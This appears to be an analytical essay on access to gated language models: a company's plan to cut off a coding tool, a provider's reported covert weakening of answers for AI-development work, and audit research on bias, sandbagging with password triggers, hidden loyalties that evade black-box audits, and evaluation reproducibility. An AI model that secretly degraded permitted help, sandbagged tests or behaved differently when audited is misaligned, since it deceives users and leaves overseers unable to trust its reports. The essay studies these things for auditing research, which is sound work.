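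Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure". According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Truell had good reason to reassure his customers, but they did have alternatives. Developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, or reach them through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that, within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

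In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC argued that OpenAI had used access to its models as a competitive tool. It said the withdrawal from Cursor strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

The cut-off would have affected a rival, but it would have done little to stop dangerous uses, because developers could have sent the same requests from Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. However, OpenAI distrusted Cursor's new owner, and Musk's testimony gave it some reason to. It had not accused Cursor's users of anything. When developers use their own accounts, OpenAI deals with each of them directly and can close one account without affecting the others. The plan was therefore consistent with OpenAI's stated reason, and also with an ordinary wish not to help a competitor.

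OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would not supply.

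OpenAI credited its reversal to technical progress by the two companies. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. If those protections solved the problem, OpenAI's worry in August was probably real. But Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product it had just bought for $60 billion. The companies have published neither the financial terms nor the details of the protections, so outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

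For three months, Cursor could not promise its customers that they would keep access to OpenAI's models, although the service never stopped. It got through this with a very rich owner and rival suppliers eager to help. A university laboratory that lost its account would have much less bargaining power.

### Claude Fable 5 and help with building AI

Anthropic went further than a written rule when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It designed the system to give worse answers, without saying so, to customers who asked for help developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document describing its tests and safeguards, and researchers found the paragraph within hours.

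The limit covered work such as building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading training across many computers, and designing AI chips. According to the original text, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the customer's prompt before it reached the model. It could also do so with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push a model's activations towards or away from some behaviour, or with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. An engineer who asked how to speed up a large training run might have received plausible but inferior code, then spent days looking for a mistake in her own work.

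Anthropic told customers whenever a weaker model had answered a request involving hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. It treated AI development differently, and at first defended this on safety grounds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains the limit. The company worried about speeding up AI development in general and, in particular, about helping other developers build equally risky systems, possibly without comparable safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Anthropic thus used the limit both for safety and to enforce a commercial rule.

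Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That figure doesn't measure the effect on people who build models for a living, since most of Claude's customers never design a training pipeline. Lambert accepted that few users would notice, but he was concerned about those few because they help people outside the leading companies use and understand AI, which he considers important for safety.

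Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to limit help with hacking and biology, however frustrating the filters were, because it did so openly. He asked why it did not handle requests about AI research as openly, and concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with an attempt to entrench its market position. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession.

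Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about the effect on safety policy generally. Goldman reports that he called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who had weighed the case for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, objected that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He argued that the frontier would still advance but power would become more unequal.

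On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking already did.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company also explained why it had hidden the limit. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, which meant fewer false alarms and an earlier release. This engineering reason is plausible, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more legitimate requests while it refined the filters. But secrecy was hardest on people whom the filter caught by mistake, because they would not have known that anything was wrong and so would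 have had no reason to complain. Outside testers would also have mismeasured the model's performance.

Making the limit visible answered the complaint about deception. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison, a software developer, thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. The change also did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic still allowed itself work that it restricted for others.

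*Behold Mythos!* objected to the limit even in its visible form, and compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write applications that compete with Microsoft's own. The comparison shows how much power a widely used product gives its owner over other companies. It is less exact in that a language model can help an engineer build its own replacement, whereas a spreadsheet program written on Windows doesn't replace Windows. This difference explains why Anthropic would want such a rule, for commercial reasons as much as for safety.

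The contents page of Anthropic's revised system card lists a section on the initial version of "our competitive use safeguards", meaning the limits on AI development. Critics can fairly cite this heading, because it shows that Anthropic classified the limits by their connection with competition in at least one part of the document, while the main explanation presented them as a response to risk. The heading doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the limits to protect its sales. The phrase may simply refer to what the terms forbid, which is using Claude to develop competing models, and a company that restricted this purely for safety could have chosen the same words.

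Whom the limits affect is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than what the company called them. One test of motive is whether a developer restricts dangerous uses or rivals, and this limit affected rivals, along with academics and open-model builders who do similar work. Designing a chip or a training pipeline hurts nobody in itself. Anthropic's own staff, meanwhile, had used the underlying model extensively before its release.

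Anthropic's defenders can reply that a rival may be dangerous. If a careless developer uses Fable 5 to finish a powerful model six months sooner, the world has six months less to prepare for it, and the people it harms may never have dealt with Anthropic. Slowing that developer could prevent more harm than refusing to help with a single cyberattack, because it could delay a system that would assist with thousands. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, called Anthropic's reasons for refusing to help others build frontier models "fully legitimate", even if the motives were partly competitive, but considered the hidden version a serious mistake.

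That reply justifies slowing developers who take poor precautions, but Anthropic restricted everyone's frontier work. In biology, it was introducing a programme to give vetted users with beneficial projects access to Mythos 5's abilities. Its explanation of the AI-development limits describes no similar exemption for careful rivals or university laboratories. Such an exemption would have matched the safety reason more closely, but it would have been difficult to run. Few companies would let a competitor inspect their unreleased work, so someone other than Anthropic would probably have had to do the vetting.

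Anthropic also had less evidence of danger from AI development than from hacking. The system card reports that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A smaller boost could still matter, particularly to a weaker laboratory with more to learn from the model. But Anthropic could show outsiders the software flaws its models had found, while for AI development it could offer only a plausible concern. Commercial advantage is therefore more likely to be part of the reason for the limit on AI development than for the limits on hacking. Anthropic also decided alone that other developers' work was risky enough to restrict, although it competes with many of them.

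## What an auditor can and cannot learn through an API

Even if a provider keeps its weights private purely for money, research suffers little as long as outsiders can answer their questions through the API, and they can answer many of them. An auditor can send prompts and tally the replies to show that a model often insults people or treats two groups differently. This method becomes expensive when a failure is very rare, and it can miss a failure entirely when the model misbehaves only under conditions the auditor hasn't thought to test.

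### What the first studies of GPT-3 found

Within about seven months of the API's launch, three groups had published studies of GPT-3 without access to its weights.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how easily language models produce abusive text. They split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half, had each model continue each first half 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. A small version of GPT-2, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights, had almost the same rates, 48% and 88%. Programs like Perspective API overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the percentages.

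The group then used GPT-2 to study where the toxicity came from and how to reduce it. Further training on non-toxic text cut the 48% to 23%. A method that uses gradients to adjust the model's activations as it generates text cut it to 17%, though the group tried only ten continuations per opening here. The group also found at least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's training text that people had shared on Reddit forums that the site had banned or restricted. An outsider could not have used the gradient method on GPT-3 or searched its training text, because OpenAI's API exposed neither the gradients nor the data.

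Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, needed far fewer queries. They gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted a completion as violent if it contained a word such as "shooting" or "kill". Sixty-six did, compared with 13 to 15% of completions about Christians. With 100 trials, chance could move the 66 by about nine in either direction, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The word list could flag harmless completions, since "shot" would match one of the paper's samples, in which two Muslims order shots of vodka. But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so such errors probably explain little of the difference.

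Earlier studies of bias had compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Abid and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's embeddings, so they asked the model to complete analogies, and 23% of the time it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist". They also found that putting a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" in front of the prompt reduced violent completions, though 20% were still violent with the six adjectives that worked best.

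Later work showed how much such findings depend on the wording of the prompt. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT and found few violent completions and only a weak bias. Violent completions became several times more frequent when they used common names associated with each religion. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either wording. An auditor who had only repeated the original prompt on InstructGPT would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. Outside researchers could correct that mistake through the API, but only because they thought to test names as well.

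In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, which took 10 to 12 hours of training. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes the institute's tests of GPT-3 the following year, which required only a written prompt. GPT-3 answered plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory neutrally. After McGuffie and Newhouse added three sample answers written from a believer's point of view, it answered later questions from that point of view too. It also continued discussions from a neo-Nazi forum in several voices.

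To avoid picking only the most striking results, McGuffie and Newhouse took each example from their first or second attempt. Their samples show that GPT-3 could write extremist text with little effort, but not how often it would do so or how many readers the text would persuade. They considered OpenAI's preventive measures strong and worried more about copies without safeguards, so their study supports the case for API gating and also shows what outsiders could do under it.

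### What each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues list the auditing techniques possible at each level of access. Their evidence ends in early 2024, so it is a better guide to which experiments an auditor can run than to which work best on current models.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run standard tests, write difficult prompts by hand, search automatically for prompts that cause failures, try prompts that made other models fail |
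| Grey-box, with token probabilities | All of this, and use the probabilities to guide the search |
| White-box, or an equivalent on the developer's machines | All of this, and search with gradients, alter activations, study the model's internal workings, fine-tune it |
| Outside-the-box | Review training data, methods, code and internal test results |

Suppose an auditor is looking for questions that lead a model to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. If she sees only the model's answers, most of her attempts look equally unsuccessful. With token probabilities, she might notice that one wording raised the chance of the dangerous dose from 0.1% to 2%, and refine that wording. With gradients, she can calculate which changes to the input would raise that chance most, instead of trying changes one by one.

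Gradients are most useful for images, where a program can change each pixel by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens, so researchers have to approximate. In 2024, some black-box searches of language models were competitive with white-box ones. The two kinds of search tend to find different failures. Black-box searches often produce ordinary sentences, while gradient-based searches can find strings that look like gibberish to people and that nobody would think to type.

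An auditor without the weights can partly make up for not having them by running a gradient-based search on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the gated one. According to Casper and colleagues, this method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. However, an auditor can't know in advance whether a weakness in one model exists in another.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Several studies removed the refusals almost entirely by training on a small number of harmful examples. This matters if someone might steal the weights or if the provider sells fine-tuning.

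Auditors can learn things from training data that they can't learn by querying the model. By searching widely used datasets, researchers found hateful material and images of child abuse that the datasets' compilers had overlooked. A model's outputs might suggest that its training data contains such material, but no number of queries would produce an inventory of it.

### The price of finding a rare failure

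An auditor who works through an API pays for every query. If a model fails on each query independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance, *np* has to be about 3, so an auditor needs about 300,000 queries to catch a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, a query with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost half a cent for the input and two and a half cents for the output, so an auditor would pay about $9,000 for 300,000 queries. If the failure she was looking for were ten times rarer, she would need ten times as many queries, which would cost about $90,000.

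A failure this rare can still matter, because a service that handled ten million such requests a day would fail on about 100 of them. The auditor also has to recognise the failure. If she checks the answers with a program that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, she will have to sort through about 300 false alarms to find roughly three real failures.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's questions resemble those that cause the failure. If a model gives bad advice only when a particular company's name appears, and none of her questions mention that company, she won't find the problem however many she sends. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor can find rare failures by paying for more queries, but to find one with an unknown trigger she needs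 a better idea of which questions to ask.

White-box access could save auditors money by directing their search towards likely failures. They would still need some random queries, because finding one input that makes a model fail isn't enough to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

### Cathy O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejected this case for deeper access in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system is hurting people, not why. The post also answers five criticisms that Casper and colleagues had made.

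They had argued that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so black-box auditors must rely on rules of thumb to choose them. O'Neil replied that she uses all the historical data she can get, from the companies or through regulators, and so sees how the system treated actual people. They had also objected that black-box access prevents auditors from studying parts of a system separately, such as the filters on its inputs and outputs. She agreed, but thought finding the faulty part was a job for whoever repairs the system.

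Casper and colleagues warned that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. O'Neil does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on many tests. When they complained that black-box methods often give unreliable explanations, she answered that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. They also objected that black-box audits offer little help with repairs. O'Neil wants auditors to stay out of repairs, because people paid to fix problems have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the ones they can fix.

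O'Neil is largely right about discrimination in a system that people already use. An experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) supports her. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers to vary widely in how differently they treated two groups. They then trained another program to estimate each classifier's gap between the groups from varying amounts of information. Giving this program access to the classifiers' internal layers as well reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the program was reasonably large. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

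These classifiers, with only five inputs each, were far simpler than a language model, but the same logic applies to larger systems. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model rejects 11% of job applications under one set of names and 10% under another. She would need about 15,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At three cents a query, the test would cost about $900, and having the model's weights would hardly improve her answer.

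O'Neil's method still needs more than an API because it relies on a company's records of past decisions, which are outside-the-box access in the classification that Casper and colleagues use. A researcher with only an API key can invent applications and see how the model judges them, but she can't see what instructions an employer gave the model, who applied, or whether the staff followed its advice. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper about data for algorithm audits, blames limited access for many disputes over whether such audits used sound methods.

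O'Neil's approach also relies on records of past harm, and a company has no such records for an ability that nobody has used yet. If a model can help with a weapon but has been trained to refuse, its outputs will look harmless until someone gets round the refusal. Consistently passing tests is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Behaviour that changes under test

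A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's account and give her better answers than other customers get. Goyal and colleagues tested a simplified version of this trick on another 1,500 small classifiers. For some queries, the imaginary developer secretly returned the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditing program that saw only the final yes-or-no answers scored 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. A score of 1 would mean that it always ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Its average rose to about 0.69 when it had access to the raw score behind each answer and all the internal layers.

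Internal access thus made detection possible, but far from certain. A language model's reply contains much more information than a yes or no, so an auditor of a commercial API might do better than guessing. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in O'Neil's argument, because an audit of outputs assumes the outputs are genuine.

A model may also perform worse on tests than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a game between two groups. One group prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other group had to find those two.

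In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, prompt the models as they liked, and use probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, for deployment. Cedar had learned to imitate a smaller model so closely that its mistakes looked natural.

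The organisers then allowed fine-tuning. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had previously identified correctly, and finished with two right out of five. Later analysis suggested that they would have caught the second sandbagger too if they'd had time to fine-tune it on the right test.

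The game used five models and one group of auditors, too few to establish a success rate. People trying to fool the auditors had trained models to hide their abilities, so hiding that arose by accident might be easier to spot. Fine-tuning also sometimes improved honest models, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities too. The auditors had more than API access in the first phase, because they held the weights and could use probes, though they did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of fine-tuning than for the value of holding the weights, and a provider can offer fine-tuning through an API.

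Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a more specific hidden behavior. They trained open-weight models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit him. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

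The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. When the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, the detection rate was zero, even if she knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When she also knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Thirty attempts is a small sample, since a technique that worked 5% of the time would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time. But without the name, every technique scored zero on all seven models the researchers had trained. The behaviour was common under the right conditions, so the auditors' difficulty was knowing what to ask.

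Reviewing the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how worrying each conversation was in random samples of the training data. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. An outsider can't do this through a commercial API, however many queries she pays for.

Some hidden behaviour leaves traces in a model's output. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and used an automated auditor to look for them. Black-box audits were more successful on models that openly used their bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A provider that hides its model's reasoning, as OpenAI does by encrypting it, may therefore remove evidence that black-box audits depend on.

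### What deeper access adds and what it cannot guarantee

Auditors with access to the weights might have failed too. The broadest comparison so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator then questioned each model using different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right.

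With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text rather than answering as an assistant. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They made the investigator slightly worse on the models that had best learned to resist questioning, partly because it can follow false leads from noisy or misleading results.

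White-box tools helped with some models but not others. One group of models expressed unusual scepticism about laws to regulate AI. Ordinary chat exposed this in only one of 16 runs, while a white-box tool that describes activations in words exposed it in 14 and the best black-box tools in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped to find this. A black-box tool found it in most runs by making the models write the user's side of the conversation. This worked because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

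AuditBench is good evidence that auditors with access to a model's weights don't always do better. It supports commercial APIs less strongly, because black-box access in the study included more than many customers get. The three best tools made a model continue raw text, write the user's messages, or start its answer with words the investigator had chosen. An API that accepts only chat messages prevents all three, even though none of them requires access to anything Casper and colleagues would call internal. Because *black-box* can describe quite different amounts of access, an auditor should report exactly what the API let her do.

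In an earlier game described by Goyal and colleagues, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. Those with access to the weights and training data could find it, and the team limited to an API did not. Since only one team was limited to an API, its failure may be due as much to the people on it as to their limited access. The other teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show that they needed the weights.

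A small amount of internal access may provide most of the benefit. Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect lies by four open-weight language models. A program given only the text of the replies did fairly well when trained on many examples. Adding the activations from the layer nearest the output raised its average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 examples, the program scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 examples and the text alone. For this task, a provider could help auditors nearly as much by revealing one layer's activations as by revealing every layer's.

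But the lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on, which models told because their instructions asked them to deceive. With full access and the most training data, they averaged 0.99 on these lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Two of the detectors did no better than guessing when models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they would normally give. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would badly overestimate her ability to catch other kinds of lies.

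White-box methods can also give auditors evidence that queries can't. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, even after a thousand good answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. If an auditor with white-box access established that the model's activations contained no trace of the user's politics, she would have much stronger grounds for thinking that the model could not adapt its answers to them.

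An auditor whose probe finds no trace of some information in a model cannot conclude that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form the probe was not built to read. Fine-tuning has the same limitation, because an ability that does not appear after a little training might appear after more. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to understand a large model thoroughly.

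Most outside auditors can't use these methods on the leading models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers often limit them to black-box access through an API and decide for themselves whether to offer more access.

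## Why findings about gated models are hard to reproduce

Outsiders can no longer check some of the first findings that auditors made about GPT-3 through its API, because OpenAI has retired the original models. *RealToxicityPrompts* tested both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2's weights can still give it the paper's 100,000 half-sentences and count the abusive replies, but outsiders can't repeat the GPT-3 tests. They also can't check whether GPT-3 really turned 66 of 100 openings about Muslims into violent stories.

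Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that research on gated models can't be reproduced once those models are withdrawn. A study can also become impossible to check while the model is still available, because the provider may have changed the model without renaming it, kept its training data secret, or let a filter or a second model answer some of the questions.

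### The withdrawal of Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a version of GPT-3 it had trained further to write computer code. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison pointed out that Codex had been in a free trial for more than a year, but thought the short notice would shake people's confidence in OpenAI as a supplier.

Academics had come to depend on Codex. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The article called this a likely undercount because it left out papers on other sites and papers still in progress. Some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without using it, so the number is a rough estimate of how many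 studies lost access to their model.

Suppose a paper reported that Codex solved 60% of a set of programming exercises, and another team got 45% from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement. The paper might contain a mistake, or GPT-3.5 might be worse at these exercises, as it was in some settings. Without access to Codex, the second team couldn't tell which.

After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex for a "limited period of time." AI Snake Oil objected that nobody outside the company knew who would qualify or how long that period would last.

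Some Codex studies were easier to reproduce than others after the model was withdrawn. In the *Patterns* editorial *Don't black box your research*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026) explain why, using a distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues. If a model wrote a program that the researchers checked, saved and used for their analysis, other people can run the program without the model. But if the model itself sorted the researchers' documents into categories, other people need the model to repeat the sorting.

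OpenAI now gives longer notice before shutting down a model. In 2023 it kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months, whereas GPT-5 customers got six months' warning. Six months is enough time to rerun an experiment if somebody already doubts the result, but it doesn't help a reader who finds the paper two years later.

According to Michaelov and colleagues, for its models to be suitable for lasting research, a provider must let users choose an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give users grounds to trust that it will do both. They knew of no provider that met all these conditions. Storing a retired model's weights would not be enough, because outsiders could use them only if the provider served the model again or let someone else run it.

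Researchers can keep part of a study reproducible by testing open-weight models alongside gated ones. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of how models handle gendered language, tested nine models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Flan-T5 and several GPT models. Other researchers can still repeat the tests on the non-GPT models, but the paper warned that the GPT results would be difficult to reproduce because OpenAI had deprecated the service used to access those models.

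### How ChatGPT changed in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured how much a model's behaviour can change when the provider updates it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion poll questions, while the June version answered 22.1% and often explained that it had no personal opinions.

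GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question after the update, but 27% of its opinions changed between the March and June versions. Some of this was chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore ran each version twice and found that answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the update must account for most of the 27%. Anyone who had published a study of GPT-3.5's political views in April would have had trouble confirming it in July.

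The study's most famous result was also its weakest. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become far less capable.

However, all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. They took this to mean that GPT-4 had never been able to do the task and had only changed its usual guess.

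Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it did hardly better than a coin toss. But the March version scored much higher than it would have by always giving the same answer, which suggests that it had some ability to tell primes from composites.

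The two groups probably disagree about the March version because they tested it on different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model that detected obvious factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the random composites and badly on the products of large primes.

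The test of programming had a similar problem. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 exercises ran without editing and passed the tests. In June, only 10% did, because the new version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. With the extra text removed, the June version's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for March. The difference is nine exercises, so chance may explain part of it, but there was no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

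These corrections weaken the claim that GPT-4 lost abilities, but they don't make a study of the March version any easier to reproduce. AI as Normal Technology accepted that the models' behaviour had changed drastically on some tasks, and behaviour is what an outsider measures through an API. The newsletter found the flaw in the prime-number test quickly because the researchers had published their questions and the models' answers.

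The study compared two dated versions that customers could request by name, so it doesn't show that OpenAI altered a dated version after releasing it. Researchers who requested only "GPT-4" risked getting a different model after an update. They could avoid this by requesting the March version and naming it in their papers, until OpenAI withdrew it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that only 62 reported which version they had used.

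Even careful researchers may be unable to explain why a result has changed. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* gives a first-hand example of scientists who, while revising an earlier paper, could no longer reproduce their own first results. They thought the provider had probably changed the model, but could not be sure. A published list of changes would help, and Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of one might be the biggest story in the argument about GPT-4.

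### Test questions the model may have seen

Outsiders can't check a gated model's training data for test questions, and researchers may help put the questions there by running their tests.

Balloccu and colleagues estimated how often researchers could have given OpenAI test data to train on during ChatGPT's first year. Of the 212 papers they reviewed, 90 used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed. In those 90 studies, researchers entered about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, they entered over 95% of the part they were using. Some also included the correct answers.

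The figure of 4.7 million counts what OpenAI was free to train on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it OpenAI used. The figure also depends partly on Balloccu and colleagues' assumption that researchers used the whole dataset when their paper did not mention taking a sample. The data leaked through the website. From March 2023 OpenAI's policy was not to train on data sent through the API, so on this point API customers were better protected than people who used the free chatbot.

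An outsider can check for contamination by giving a model the first half of a test question and seeing whether it supplies the second half word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the question. Failing to do so is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because some gated models have filters that stop them from repeating their training text, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without memorising it. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved, after updates, on tests it had already been given. Either contamination or a general improvement in the model could explain this.

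In some fields, contamination can reverse a study's conclusion. Psychologists sometimes use a language model to measure how well a language task can be done using only patterns learned from text. If the model does as well as people, then people may need only those patterns too. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* warns that a model trained on the test may score too high, leading researchers to wrongly dismiss other explanations of human performance.

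Using new questions is the best defence against testing a model on questions it has trained on. For their programming test, Chen and colleagues picked exercises whose first public solutions dated from December 2022 or later. But questions stop being new once someone tests a model on them in a way that lets the provider keep them for training. Researchers who repeat the study later may therefore need different questions, and that change alone may produce a different score.

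### When a different model answers

Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of knowing which part of a commercial service produced an answer. Besides the language model, the service may include hidden instructions, web search, and filters on inputs and outputs. Services with automatic fallback also include a second language model.

Suppose an auditor gives 1,000 equally hard questions to a service whose main model would get 80% right and whose fallback model would get 60% right. If the provider sends 200 of the questions to the fallback model, the main model gets 640 of its 800 right and the fallback model gets 120 of its 200 right. The auditor counts 760 correct answers and publishes a score of 76%, which is not the accuracy of either model.

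The error is large enough to change a ranking. A rival model that scored 78% would appear better than the main model, although it is worse. If the provider then adjusted its filter to reroute only 50 questions, a second auditor would get 79% and might conclude that the model had improved. If the filter instead refused the 200 questions, and the auditor counted refusals as wrong answers, the score would be 64%.

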